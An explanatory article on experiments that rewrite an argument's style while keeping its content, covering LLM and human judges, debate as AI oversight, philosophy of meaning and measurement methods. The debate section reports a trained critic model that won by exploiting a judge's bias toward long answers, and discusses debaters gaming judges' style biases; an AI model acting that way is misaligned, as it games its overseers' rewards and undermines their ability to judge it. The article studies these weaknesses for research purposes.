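# Experiments that rewrite an argument's style while keeping its content the same

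## What these experiments do and why they are run

A style-rewrite experiment measures how much an argument's style affects the verdicts judges give it. The experimenter rewrites an argument in other styles without changing its content, shows the versions to judges and compares their verdicts. A judge is a person or language model that scores a text, chooses between texts or decides who won a debate. Content means the argument's claims, reasons, evidence and stated certainty. Style means how the writer expresses them, including tone, length, emphasis, word choice and layout.

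Four versions of a short argument about a bridge illustrate the method. The first is neutral, the second is confident, the third is longer, and the fourth uses bullet points.

1. The city should close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Inspectors found cracks in two of its supports, and the detour adds only six minutes.
2. The city must close the Mill Street bridge for repairs, plain and simple. Inspectors found cracks in two of its supports, and the detour adds a mere six minutes.
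3. When it comes to the bridge on Mill Street, the thing for the city to do is to close it so that repairs can take place. The inspectors who went to look at it found that there were cracks in two of its supports, and as for the detour, the time that it adds to a journey is only six minutes.
4. The city should close the Mill Street bridge for repairs:
   - inspectors found cracks in two of its supports
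   - the detour adds only six minutes

Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns each of 400 readers one version of the argument and asks them to rate its strength from 1 to 10. The neutral version averages 6.1 and the confident one 6.5. Random assignment should make the groups alike except for chance differences, and both texts give the same reasons, so the difference in wording is left to explain the 0.4-point gap. The weak step is the assumption that the reasons are the same. Even in this example, "must" arguably claims more than "should", and a longer version can easily introduce an extra reason.

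Versions 2 to 4 are rewrites. A rewrite should differ from the original in only one chosen feature of style, called the target attribute. Any other change is an off-target change.

Many of the judges in this literature are language models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a strong model scores, ranks or compares other models' answers as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use these verdicts to rank and train models. They also train reward models, which predict human preferences, and use the scores to train language models. *VoirDire* (2026), which reuses a set of answers to 142 questions, contains a typical test item. One answer explains why we have night and day, and the language model GPT-4 rewrote it with a heading, bold type and emojis. Ten model judges rate answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The rewrites in that set can also rephrase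 or expand the answer, so the emojis may not be the reason for a higher score.

### Debate as a way of supervising AI

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge who has followed the exchange picks the winner. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of dispute to a point that a person can settle, rather than compare every possible destination. The two systems are trained to win against each other. The proposal depends on the claim that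 it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the hope is that both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Irving and colleagues hoped that arguing "convincingly" would mean bringing out subtle arguments and counterpoints, not salesmanship, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when the winning answer is also the accurate one. The reward goes to whichever side the judge picks, so training strengthens whatever moves the judge, including style. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model's votes as the reward. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew substantially, and it soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's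 bias toward long answers. With limits of up to 150 words, debate kept the judge reliable for much longer than training without a critic did, though the limits also kept the critic from explaining itself fully. Human judges respond to more than presentation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. But presentation also affects human judges if Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) are right, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, that manipulative rhetoric shifts verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that uses it. A trick that both sides can use equally well may cancel out, but it is a danger in close debates where the side with the worse case benefits more from it.

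### Why comparing ordinary texts fails

Comparing the ratings of existing arguments in different styles is easier than rewriting arguments, but it can confuse the effect of style with the effect of content, because better arguments are often also better written. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative texts happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting. An analyst who compares the average scores of negative and positive texts will measure the typos along with the sentiment, and can find a large "effect of sentiment" in a reward model that does not respond to sentiment at all.

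Style and content can vary together in real collections of arguments. In the arguments that *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) examines, poor spelling correlates with readers' complaints that an argument is unclear or hard to follow (0.47). Longer arguments often contain more reasons, so a reader who prefers a longer argument may prefer it for its reasons. A survey, *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), calls length's power to predict perceived quality questionable and notes that dataset makers try to control for length.

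*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) also found that style was related to the strength of the content, in 118 public debates whose live audiences voted before and after. Its statistical model inferred which topics were inherently strong for each side. Speakers used more "we" and more negative emotion when discussing their side's strong topics, and more "you" and more positive language when discussing its weak ones. An analyst who noticed only that winners say "we" might therefore credit the pronoun with an effect of the topics. Linguistic features alone predicted the winner in 66.1% of the debates, and features combined with inferred topic strength in 73.7%. The 66.1% does not measure the effect of style on an audience, because the features partly reflect the strength of the case.

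Analysts can try to correct for this after the fact. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) relates storytelling, emotion and hedging to ratings in two existing collections, one based on general judgments of quality and the other on whether individuals were persuaded. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) explains what such work would have to estimate, such as how much sooner a complaint would get an answer if its writer had made it polite and kept the topic, sentiment and everything else the same. It proposes a statistical adjustment for the rest of the text. That adjustment can only be as good as the analyst's measurements of the text, whereas rewriting the complaint produces the polite version directly.

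### The average effect of a style attribute

Let X be the question or prompt, Y(1) a text that has the target attribute, and Y(0) the same text without it. Let R be the judge's verdict as a number: a score, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average effect of the attribute is then

τ = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

where E stands for the average over all the texts of interest. In words: take each text in both versions, subtract the verdict on the version without the attribute from the verdict on the version with it, and average the differences. If three arguments score 5, 6 and 7 in neutral form and 6, 6 and 7.5 in confident form, the differences are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the average effect is half a point.

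Comparing ordinary texts instead estimates E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0], where W records whether a text already has the attribute, so the two averages are taken over different texts. Suppose arguments originally written in a confident style average 7.2 and hesitant ones average 5.8, a gap of 1.4, but rewriting the same arguments from hesitant to confident raises their scores by only 0.4. The remaining 1.0 point of the gap comes from other differences between confident writers' arguments and hesitant writers' arguments.

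The average effect also depends on which texts are included. Reber and colleagues separate the effect among texts that already have the attribute from the effect among texts that lack it, and the two can differ substantially. For example, adding confidence to a hesitant argument may help it less than removing confidence from a confident argument would hurt it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the isolated effect, which is the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over variations in the rest of the text, from the natural effect, which also includes the effect of the language that usually accompanies the attribute. Which one matters depends on the question. A debater who learns to sound confident will probably pick up the accompanying habits too, so the natural effect may predict the outcome of a debate better, even though it explains less.

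The experimenter starts with only one version of the text and must produce the other by rewriting it. Any unintended changes the rewriter makes then affect the measured difference between the two. Some researchers therefore rewrite the new version back into the original style and compare the two rewrites, so that both texts have passed through the rewriter.

### The main choices of design

An experimenter has to decide whether each judge sees one version or both. A person who reads both the plain and the confident version may guess the purpose of the study or remember their first verdict. Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate to avoid such carry-over. This design needs a larger sample, because different people judge each version and their differences in leniency add noise to the comparison. The choice is easier when the judge is a language model, because the same model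 can judge every version in a fresh session, with no memory of the previous one.

Judges can also score texts one at a time or choose between two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the trade-off. Comparing two texts gives the judge a reference point and agrees better with human verdicts, but it leads both human and model judges to give more weight to superficial traits such as tone and verbosity. The order of the texts can also affect the outcome, so experimenters often run both orders and combine the results. Scoring one text at a time is more vulnerable to texts designed to fool the judge.

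Whether a judge compares answers directly or scores each one separately can greatly change the result of a style experiment. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge pairs of answers, then made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering and asked again. The rewritten answer beat the other in about 35% of cases when the models compared the two directly, and in about 9% when they scored each separately. A coarse scoring scale also produces few reversals, so the 9% alone would not show that separate scoring is the better method. In another test, though, separate scores still ranked an answer that followed its formatting instructions above an assertive one that broke them, while accuracy in direct comparisons fell sharply. It is less clear how much of the 35% is due to tone, because rewording alone can reverse a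 close verdict. Only a paraphrase control, a version reworded without changing the attribute being tested, would show how often that happens.

An experimenter can compare a text with its own rewrite or with a rival text. Comparing a text with its own rewrite isolates style but is artificial, since two debaters seldom make the same case. Rewriting one of two competing texts is closer to a real contest and shows whether style can overcome a difference in quality. However, if the experimenter rewrites only one text, only that text carries the rewriter's habits. Rewriting both, one toward the target attribute and the other without it, makes the comparison fairer.

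The last choice is who does the rewriting. A careful human writer can preserve the meaning but produces few texts, and each writer makes slightly different changes. A fixed template, such as putting "I am certain that" before every claim, makes the same change each time, but the prose is stilted and the notion of confidence is narrow. Language models can produce many fluent rewrites. Reber and colleagues used one to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for roughly $60, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. Tripathi and colleagues gave more detailed instructions, telling the rewriter to leave facts and figures alone and even to preserve mistakes. The wording of the instructions also determines which attribute is changed. The "prolix" prompt used by Tripathi and colleagues calls for technical vocabulary and an expert's manner, so an effect under that label may have little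 to do with length.

### Units in which researchers report effects

A percentage-point shift is the difference between how often two versions of a case win. If 50 of 100 judges side with the neutral version and 58 of another 100 side with the confident version, the shift is 8 percentage points.

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite meant to change only the style. If a judge decides 100 pairs of texts, and 20 verdicts change when one text in each pair is rewritten to sound more confident, the flip rate is 20%. Ten of those flips may go toward the confident text and ten away from it, making the percentage-point shift zero. Tripathi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting only flips toward the rewritten answer.

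A flip rate also needs a baseline, because a model may change its verdict even when the text stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed two older OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that pair. Two single runs disagree more often than that. If the verdicts on a pair split 86 to 14, two runs differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The study is small and its pairs were close by design, so another experiment's baseline should come from repeated runs of its own judge on its own unchanged texts.

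The simplest way to report the effect is in points on the rating scale. The bridge argument's rating rose from 6.1 to 6.5, an effect of 0.4 points. Researchers also need to state the scale, because 0.4 points is a larger part of a scale from 1 to 7 than of one from 1 to 10.

The standardized mean difference divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. With a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 0.4 points becomes 0.2. Reber and colleagues report this measure, as Cohen's d, because reward model scores have no natural unit. One of their models, for example, gives film reviews scores such as −7.6 and −5.6. Standardizing allows comparison across scales but makes the result depend on how varied the texts are. The standard deviations for Yagubyan's closely matched answers were only 0.6 and 0.9 on a ten-point scale, so the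 same 0.4 points would become between 0.4 and 0.7.

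## When a change of wording also changes the argument

Many changes of wording, such as the change from "should" to "must" in the bridge example, could count as either style or content. Philosophers of language have worked on such cases since the 1890s. Gottlob Frege and H. P. Grice drew distinctions that settle many of them and explain why others have no clear answer.

### The thought and its colouring

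The German logician Frege separated the thought a sentence expresses, which is true or false, from whatever else the wording adds. In *Der Gedanke*, Frege (1918) held that the thought stays the same when a writer swaps one German word for a horse for another, such as the neutral *Pferd* for *Mähre*, a nag. He held that swapping "and" for "but" also leaves the thought unchanged. A speaker who says "but" hints that what follows is unexpected, but the sentence isn't false if everyone expected it. A speaker who says "Alfred has not come yet" hints that someone expects Alfred, but if he hasn't come, the sentence is true even if nobody expects him.

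In *Sense and Reference* (1948, translated from an 1892 essay), Frege wrote that a translation should differ from the original at most in the ideas its words call up, which include their "coloring and shading". Someone who rewrites an argument's style has to meet the same standard.

Experimenters can check whether a rewording changes the argument by asking whether one version could be true and the other false. "This dog howled all night" and "This cur howled all night" pass this test, because whenever one is true, so is the other. "Road salt caused the cracks" and "Road salt may have caused the cracks" fail. If frost caused the cracks, the first sentence is false, but the second may still have been a fair statement of what the inspectors knew.

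Two versions can pass the test and still differ for a reader. Sander (2019) points out in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* that only some colourings communicate something. A speaker who says "cur" communicates dislike. A speaker who chooses the passive voice, or the informal *tu* over the formal *vous* in French, normally communicates nothing further and is just following a rule or a preference of style. Colourings of this second kind are safer to vary in an experiment.

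Two versions of an argument can also express the same thoughts but make different claims. Frege noted that a yes-or-no question contains the same thought as the matching statement but does not assert it. Rewriting "The bridge is unsafe" as "Is the bridge unsafe?" therefore removes the claim. Experimenters have to check that both versions assert the same things equally firmly, as well as that they express the same thoughts.

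### What readers infer from the choice of words

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explained how people mean more than they say, and called what a speaker implies in this way an implicature. In one of his examples, a reviewer who could have written that Miss X sang "Home Sweet Home" writes instead that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score". Readers notice that the reviewer avoided a short, ordinary word and infer a reason, most obviously that she sang terribly. The two sentences report nearly the same event, so a careless experimenter might treat the second as just a longer version of the first, even though it adds an insult.

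Most rewording leaves the argument unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, conversational implicatures usually depend on what a person says and not on how they say it. If Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, she can answer "I have to work" or "I've got a shift" and mean no either way. One exception is wording that attracts attention to itself. Particular words can also make a difference. A speaker who says that the queen is English "and therefore brave" implies that bravery follows from being English, but a speaker who says "and brave" would rarely imply this. Rewriters change connecting words frequently, often without noticing.

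The same entry distinguishes lying from misleading. Barb has lied if she does not have to work, but she has only misled Alan if she does have to work and is going to the party anyway. A debater can exploit this distinction by implying a doubtful claim instead of stating it, which leaves the opponent with no false sentence to quote.

Some psychologists set a stricter standard for treating two wordings as equivalent. People rate ground beef more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The reference entry *Framing Effects* describes the common view that such results show incoherent decision making, since the descriptions are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that logical equivalence is not enough. They require "information equivalence", which means that a reader can infer nothing relevant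 to the choice from which description the speaker uses. The beef labels may well fail that requirement. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" may imply that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who responds to that difference is using information about how the product compares with others. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses such pairs to ask where the meaning of a sentence ends and inference about the speaker begins. If the comparison with ordinary beef is part of the meaning, the two labels differ in content even on a narrow definition.

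### How far the content can stay fixed

The table orders nine common changes roughly from those that can preserve the content to those that cannot.

| Change | Before | After | Can the content stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Inspectors found cracks in two supports. | The inspectors who went to look found that there were cracks in two of the supports. | Yes |
| Layout | Close the bridge, because trucks will widen the cracks. | • Close the bridge • Trucks will widen the cracks | Yes, if the links between points stay |
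| Repetition | The supports are cracked. | The supports are cracked. There are cracks in the supports. | Yes, if the repeat adds no detail |
| Emotional wording | The council delayed the repairs. | The council recklessly delayed the repairs. | Only if the new words add no evaluation |
| Favourable emphasis | Of 20 bridges repaired this way, 5 cracked again. | Of 20 bridges repaired this way, 15 stayed sound. | The numbers can, but readers may infer different things |
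| Confidence | Road salt may have caused the cracks. | Road salt caused the cracks. | Rarely |
| Explanation | The cracks make the bridge unsafe. | The cracks make the bridge unsafe, because water gets in and rusts the steel. | No |
| New reason | Close the bridge, because its supports are cracked. | Close the bridge, because its supports are cracked and its railings are loose. | No |
| Citation | Inspectors found cracks in two supports. | Inspectors found cracks in two supports (County Bridge Survey, 2025). | No |

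Padding is the cleanest way to make a text longer, because the extra words add no new facts. The main danger is that readers will look for a reason behind the padding if it is strange enough, as in the review of Miss X.

Changing the layout is also fairly safe when the rewriter only adds headings or bold type and keeps the words the same. Turning prose into bullets is riskier because it tends to remove words like "because". Readers often restore the missing link. *Implicating* (Bianchi, 2013) gives the example "Tom ate the shrimp and got food poisoning", which everyone understands to mean that the shrimp made Tom ill, although the speaker never says so. In an argument, though, the link may be what the two sides dispute. If they agree that a bridge has cracks and carries trucks, but disagree about whether trucks will widen the cracks, a list of the agreed facts leaves out the disputed claim.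 The order of bullets can also change what readers infer. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* uses a couple who "fell in love and got married" to explain that an audience expects a speaker to present events in the order they happened. "The city cut its maintenance budget and inspectors found cracks" suggests that the cut led to the cracks. With the halves reversed, the city seems to have cut the budget after learning of the cracks.

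In practice, restating a claim often adds something to it. Younis, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrasing is not arguing, but it is still persuasive*, had participants read 32 two-sentence statements each and rate their persuasiveness on a slider from "not at all" to "very". The first sentence made a claim, for instance that drones allow highly discriminate strikes. The second restated the claim in more general or more specific terms, gave a new reason or was neutral filler. Average ratings from 180 participants were 47.0 for statements with filler, 47.2 for those with a general restatement, 49.2 for those with a specific restatement and 50.8 for those with a new reason. The general restatement was no more persuasive than filler, and a Bayesian analysis supported the absence of a difference. The specific restatement was more persuasive than filler to a statistically significant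 degree, but the Bayesian analysis did not find substantial evidence for that difference.

So the version that may have helped was the one that added detail. In the drone example, the specific restatement added a new point, the ability to hit hostile vehicles. An earlier experiment by Koszowy and colleagues, which Younis and colleagues partly replicated, has a similar problem. One of its restatements of "It's disgraceful to behave in such a way" was "This country also thinks it's disgraceful", which is a new claim about public opinion. Neither experiment shows that saying the same thing twice persuades people. The 2023 study also had no condition with the first sentence alone, so it cannot show whether filler helps or hurts.

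Emotional wording ranges from expressing a feeling to making a new claim. "Sadly, the council delayed the repairs" expresses a feeling about the delay. "The council recklessly delayed the repairs" accuses the council of ignoring a known danger, and the council could reply that it had no warning. A useful check is whether an opponent could deny the added word while accepting the rest of the sentence. The check gives no clear answer for swear words and slurs, which philosophers disagree about. Sander reports David Kaplan's view that "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted" but that the reverse does not hold. On that view, "damn" adds to what the sentence logically conveys, whereas Frege would have called the two sentences equivalent.

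Emphasising favourable results works like the beef labels. If every repaired bridge either stayed sound or cracked again, "15 of 20 stayed sound" and "5 of 20 cracked again" give the same numbers. But the first may suggest that such repairs usually do worse, and the second that they usually do better. Leaving out a result is a larger change. Grice describes a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is bad at philosophy, because a teacher with anything good to say about the candidate's philosophy would have said it. Readers of an argument seldom know which results the writer had, so they may fail to draw a similar conclusion when they should.

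Changes in confidence cause the most trouble because researchers often treat them as changes in tone. Replacing "may have caused" with "caused" makes a different claim that needs stronger evidence. The hedged version understates strong evidence, but it is more accurate when the evidence is weak, and a judge who prefers it in that case has assessed the content correctly. The same problem arises for PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark on hedged answers. A rewriter can avoid it by keeping every "may", "some" and "probably" and adding only phrases such as "it is true that", which Frege thought left the thought unchanged. Adding "I am certain that" works less well because it makes a claim about the writer's state of mind.

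Added confidence can also lower a reader's trust. Grice imagines someone who is asked whether something is true and who adds, unasked, that it is certain and lists the evidence. The listener may doubt that the speaker is really so sure if the addition seems unintentional, or take it to suggest that the matter is controversial if it seems deliberate. A confident rewrite may therefore lower an argument's rating by making readers suspicious, which an experimenter could mistake for a dislike of confident tone.

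Explanations and new reasons both add content to an argument. An explanation shows how a reason supports the conclusion, which gives the reader more to evaluate and the opponent more to attack. A new reason supports the conclusion independently, so it can still hold if the original reason fails. If a longer rewrite includes new reasons, as the verbose speeches in one debate experiment did, an experimenter who finds that length helped has measured the combined effect of padding and new reasons.

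Any citation that the rewriter adds, rather than moves or reformats, is new evidence. A rewriter who adds "County Bridge Survey, 2025", for example, claims that this document exists and that it reports the cracks. If the claim is true, a careful judge has better grounds for believing the argument than before. If the rewriter invented the citation, the new version contains a falsehood that the original did not, and a judge who cannot look it up cannot tell that it is false. An experiment with invented citations is therefore a good test of whether judges fall for false evidence, but it cannot show how they respond to style.

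### Whether reacting to style is a mistake

Many discussions of judges' biases rely on an argument like this one:

1. The two versions have the same content.
2. Only content bears on whether an answer is correct.
3. So a judge whose task is to decide whether the answer is correct should give both versions the same verdict.

The first premise is false for many of the changes in the table. The second confuses what makes an answer correct with evidence that it is correct. Only the content makes an answer correct, but other things can be evidence. A customer who knows nothing about engines may reasonably take a mechanic's tidy workshop as a sign of care, even though it doesn't make the diagnosis right. Clear structure, correct spelling and exact wording might also be signs that a writer knows the subject or has checked the work.

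How much a sign of this kind should move the judge depends on how often it accompanies correct and wrong answers:

odds of being correct, given the style = prior odds × P(style | correct) / P(style | wrong)

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones have a polished style. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, so a polished answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If judges can't check the content further, one who gives polish some weight will do better than one who ignores it.

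The reply is that these percentages change once advocates know what the judge rewards. If every advocate polishes every answer, the ratio becomes 1 and a polished answer again has a 50% chance of being correct. The relation can also reverse. If advocates with wrong answers always add polish, because they have little else to offer, while only 80% of those with correct answers do, a polished answer has a 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, chance of being correct. A judge who still assumes the old 60% would then favor answers that are more likely to be wrong.

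This reply works best for features that are easy to imitate. The film-review rewrites by Reber and colleagues cost around a tenth of a cent each. At that price, a judge can learn very little from polish about who has the better case. Features that are harder to produce for a wrong answer may still be informative. If a false proof has to become vague at the step where it fails, a clear explanation of every step is evidence that the proof is right, even when it comes from an advocate who wants to win. The case for debate depends on a similar claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

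Implicature has a similar weakness. People work out what a speaker means by presuming that the speaker is cooperating, and Grice conceded that this account does not fit quarrels well. He added that a speaker who quietly breaks the rules of cooperation is liable to mislead. When a friend mentions that 15 of 20 repairs succeeded, the listener may infer from the choice of figure that this is a good result, but the listener can't infer this from a debater's choice, because the debater wants to win.

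Presentation can also affect trust more than reasons do. In a second experiment, Younis and colleagues asked 179 participants how trustworthy the speakers seemed. Speakers who restated a claim more specifically averaged 53.8, while those who gave a new reason averaged 51.1. The researchers suggest that listeners are less guarded when they do not notice that someone is arguing, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The difference is also under three points. Still, a debater who wanted to look honest could conclude that restating a point works at least as well as defending it.

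A judge can therefore react to style reasonably and still reach the wrong verdict. In a rewrite experiment the experimenter assigns the style, so it is no evidence of the answer's quality. The judge usually does not know this and may rely on a habit that works on ordinary texts. Sher and McKenzie make a related point about framing, that people who respond differently to two versions can be called irrational only if the versions are equivalent in information as well as logic. In oversight by debate, however, a reasonable habit is no safer than an unreasonable one if the debaters can learn to exploit it.

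### Tasks where clarity counts

The argument above assumes that the judge's task is to find the correct answer, but many judging tasks have a different goal. A teacher grading essays should reward clear organisation, because writing clearly is part of what the students are learning. A helpful heading may make an answer more useful to someone who asks an assistant why we have night and day, and a judge who scores that answer higher has not obviously made an error. Frege wrote that what is essential depends on one's purpose, and that a lover of beautiful language may care about what a logician ignores.

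A judge who only has to decide which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is right has no good reason to prefer the better-written one. But if the instructions are to "choose the better answer", "better" could mean more accurate, more useful or more pleasant to read. A reward model trained on such choices will reward a mixture of all three. Before calling a preference for the clearer answer a bias, an experimenter should check that the judges were told to ignore clarity.

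Debate falls between these cases. The question has a true answer, but the judge can find it only by following the debaters' reasoning, and clear writing makes that easier. Clarity has helped if the judge sides with a debater because it showed that the argument was sound. It should also expose bad arguments, so it should help the side that is right, whichever side writes clearly. Testing this prediction can separate useful clarity from mere persuasion.

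### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In one design, readers give their verdict and then write down the claims they took from the text. If readers of the confident version list "road salt caused the cracks" and readers of the hedged version list "road salt may have caused the cracks", the rewrite changed the content. Asking readers for particular claims works better than asking them how similar two texts are. In a third experiment by Younis and colleagues, 93 participants gave specific restatements a similarity rating of 67.1 and general ones 70.7, so the added detail barely lowered the score. Researchers can check equivalence in other ways, but readers' own lists also show what the text implied to them.

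Comparing only those readers of the two versions who listed the same claims is risky, because the rewrite may have affected which claims readers listed. Readers who drew a cautious conclusion from a confident text may be unusually sceptical people who would have judged any version harshly.

A second design varies both style and correctness. The experimenter writes correct and wrong answers, each in a plain and a clear version, and counts how many readers accept each version. The invented figures below show two possible results.

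| | Correct, plain | Correct, clear | Wrong, plain | Wrong, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear style persuades | 70% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Clear style helps readers check | 70% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

In the first row, clearer writing persuades ten more readers in every hundred whether the answer is correct or wrong, so readers are no better at telling the two apart. In the second row, the gap between correct and wrong answers grows from 30 points to 50. An experiment that used only correct answers would find the same ten-point gain in both rows, so its results would not show which row applied.

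In a third design, the experimenter tells some judges that a coin toss decided each text's style. If the effect of style disappears for those judges, the others were probably treating the writer's choice as evidence. If it persists, the judges either cannot set the style aside or are responding to a difference in content that the experimenter missed. Some judges may not believe the instruction, and others may overcorrect and mark down the polished version. The method works well for layout, padding and pairs like "75% lean" and "25% fat", where only the choice of wording could be informative. It works poorly for expressions of confidence, because a reader who learns that a coin decided between "caused" and "may have caused" no longer knows how sure the author was. In that case the instruction removes part of the argument as well as the style.

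## How researchers check that two versions say the same thing

Researchers can restrict what a rewriter may change, or they can let the rewriter work freely and compare the two texts afterwards. Restrictions protect the argument's content more reliably but allow only small changes of style. Free rewriting can change the whole tone of a text, but researchers then need a similarity score, a language model or human raters to find out what else changed.

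### Fixed text around an unchanged answer

The strictest method leaves the answer unchanged and adds a fixed sentence before or after it. A program can compare the answer in both versions character by character to confirm that no claim has changed.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method for four of the seven cues they tested on language-model judges. They collected six models' answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each cue. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10. One question asks where a man is if he is lying on soft moss and looking up at trees. The table shows what happened to the answer, which gives reasons for concluding that he is in a forest.

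| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Change to the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | "GPT-2:" before the answer | None |
| Bandwagon | Note that 96% of reviewers rated it high-quality | Note that 19% did | None |
| Refinement | Note that someone carefully revised it | Note that no human reviewed it | None |
| Diversity | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate provided it | Note that a known extremist provided it | None |
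| Authority | An academic citation and reference | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | Inserted marks, same prose |
| Verbosity | Extra phrases | Fewer words | Rewritten prose |
| Sentiment | Scholarly vocabulary | Exasperated, gloomy wording | Rewritten prose |

A judge can receive different information even when the answer itself is unchanged. For example, a note that only 19% of reviewers liked the answer is a claim about its quality, and if the claim is true, the judge has some reason to lower the score. The first four cues in the table are labels attached to an answer, and the authority cue adds or questions evidence. Only verbosity and sentiment change the style.

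### Rules for spelling and punctuation

Researchers can alter the answer itself with a program that follows fixed rules and still control every kind of edit. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such a program in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* to test whether messy typing affects language models that check text for social bias. Each of their 3,822 texts responds to a question, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and the model decides whether the text supports one person, the other or neither. The program added typing errors, used informal spellings, removed punctuation, or did all three. Another version combined the informal spellings with sentence-ending particles from several varieties of English, such as "lah" from Singapore.

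Ryu and colleagues infer from their editing rules that the meaning stayed the same. The rules change spelling and punctuation, and by design they never add, remove or reorder content words, so a text that supported neither person before the edit should support neither afterwards. They acknowledge that they did not check this for each text and ran no human study.

The researchers' own examples show why someone should have checked the edited text. The informal rules can add "idk", short for "I don't know", to a sentence that says "we do know". The typing errors turn the name Debra Reeves into "Derba Reevea", and the combined edits turn it into "dwbraaa reevse", although the judge has to match that name to one of two options. These examples come from the heaviest setting. The main results use a lighter one, which altered between 16% and 47% of the words, depending on the type of edit. But even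 a light rule can change the meaning by accident, as when removing the apostrophe turns "we're" into "were".

At the lighter setting, between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the type of edit. With typing errors, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B switched from "neither" to one of the two people in 240 cases and in the opposite direction in only 2. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, a difference that chance could explain. The added "idk" probably did not cause Llama's pattern, since the typing-error version contains no such fillers and an admission of ignorance should push a judge towards "neither". Damaged names could have caused it, because a judge that can't read a name may pick the option with the most similar spelling. Ryu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Their result shows that untidy text can change a weak judge's verdicts,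 but it is less clear that the judge received the same information both times.

### Checking that figures, citations and hedges survive

When a language model rewrites the prose freely, a program can still extract every number, citation and label from both versions and list the differences. Researchers also run this kind of check on whole rewritten manuscripts. If the program finds no differences, none of these items has been lost or added, but some may now refer to the wrong thing. For example, a rewrite that changed "The repairs take nine weeks and the detour adds six minutes" to "The repairs take six weeks and the detour adds nine minutes" would pass the check, even though both claims are now wrong.

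Experimenters can treat hedges the same way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists words that express doubt, such as "may", "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and words that express confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely". A program counts the matches but skips any that closely follow a negation, so "not clearly" does not count as confidence. An experimenter could run both lists on each version of an argument and flag every pair with different counts. This would catch a change from "road salt may have caused the cracks" to "road salt caused the cracks", but would miss the change if the first version were "the evidence points to road salt", because neither sentence would contain a listed word.

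### Similarity scores

Researchers who build systems for changing the style of a text, a field called text style transfer, usually measure content preservation with a similarity score. The simplest scores count the words or phrases that two texts share. Others use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

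similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is found by multiplying the two vectors' matching entries and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

A crude version, in which each entry of the vector records whether a word occurs, shows why a dropped "not" has so little effect. Take these sentences:

- Salt did not cause cracks in the bridge supports.
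- Salt did cause cracks in the bridge supports.
- No cracks in the bridge supports came from salt.

The opening sentence has nine different words. The sentence without "not" shares eight of them and scores 8 / √(9 × 8), or 0.94. The sentence beginning with "No" makes the original claim in other words, but it shares only six and scores 6 / 9, or 0.67. An experimenter who kept the higher-scoring version would keep the one that contradicts the original. The problem is worse in longer texts, because one word is a smaller part of the text.

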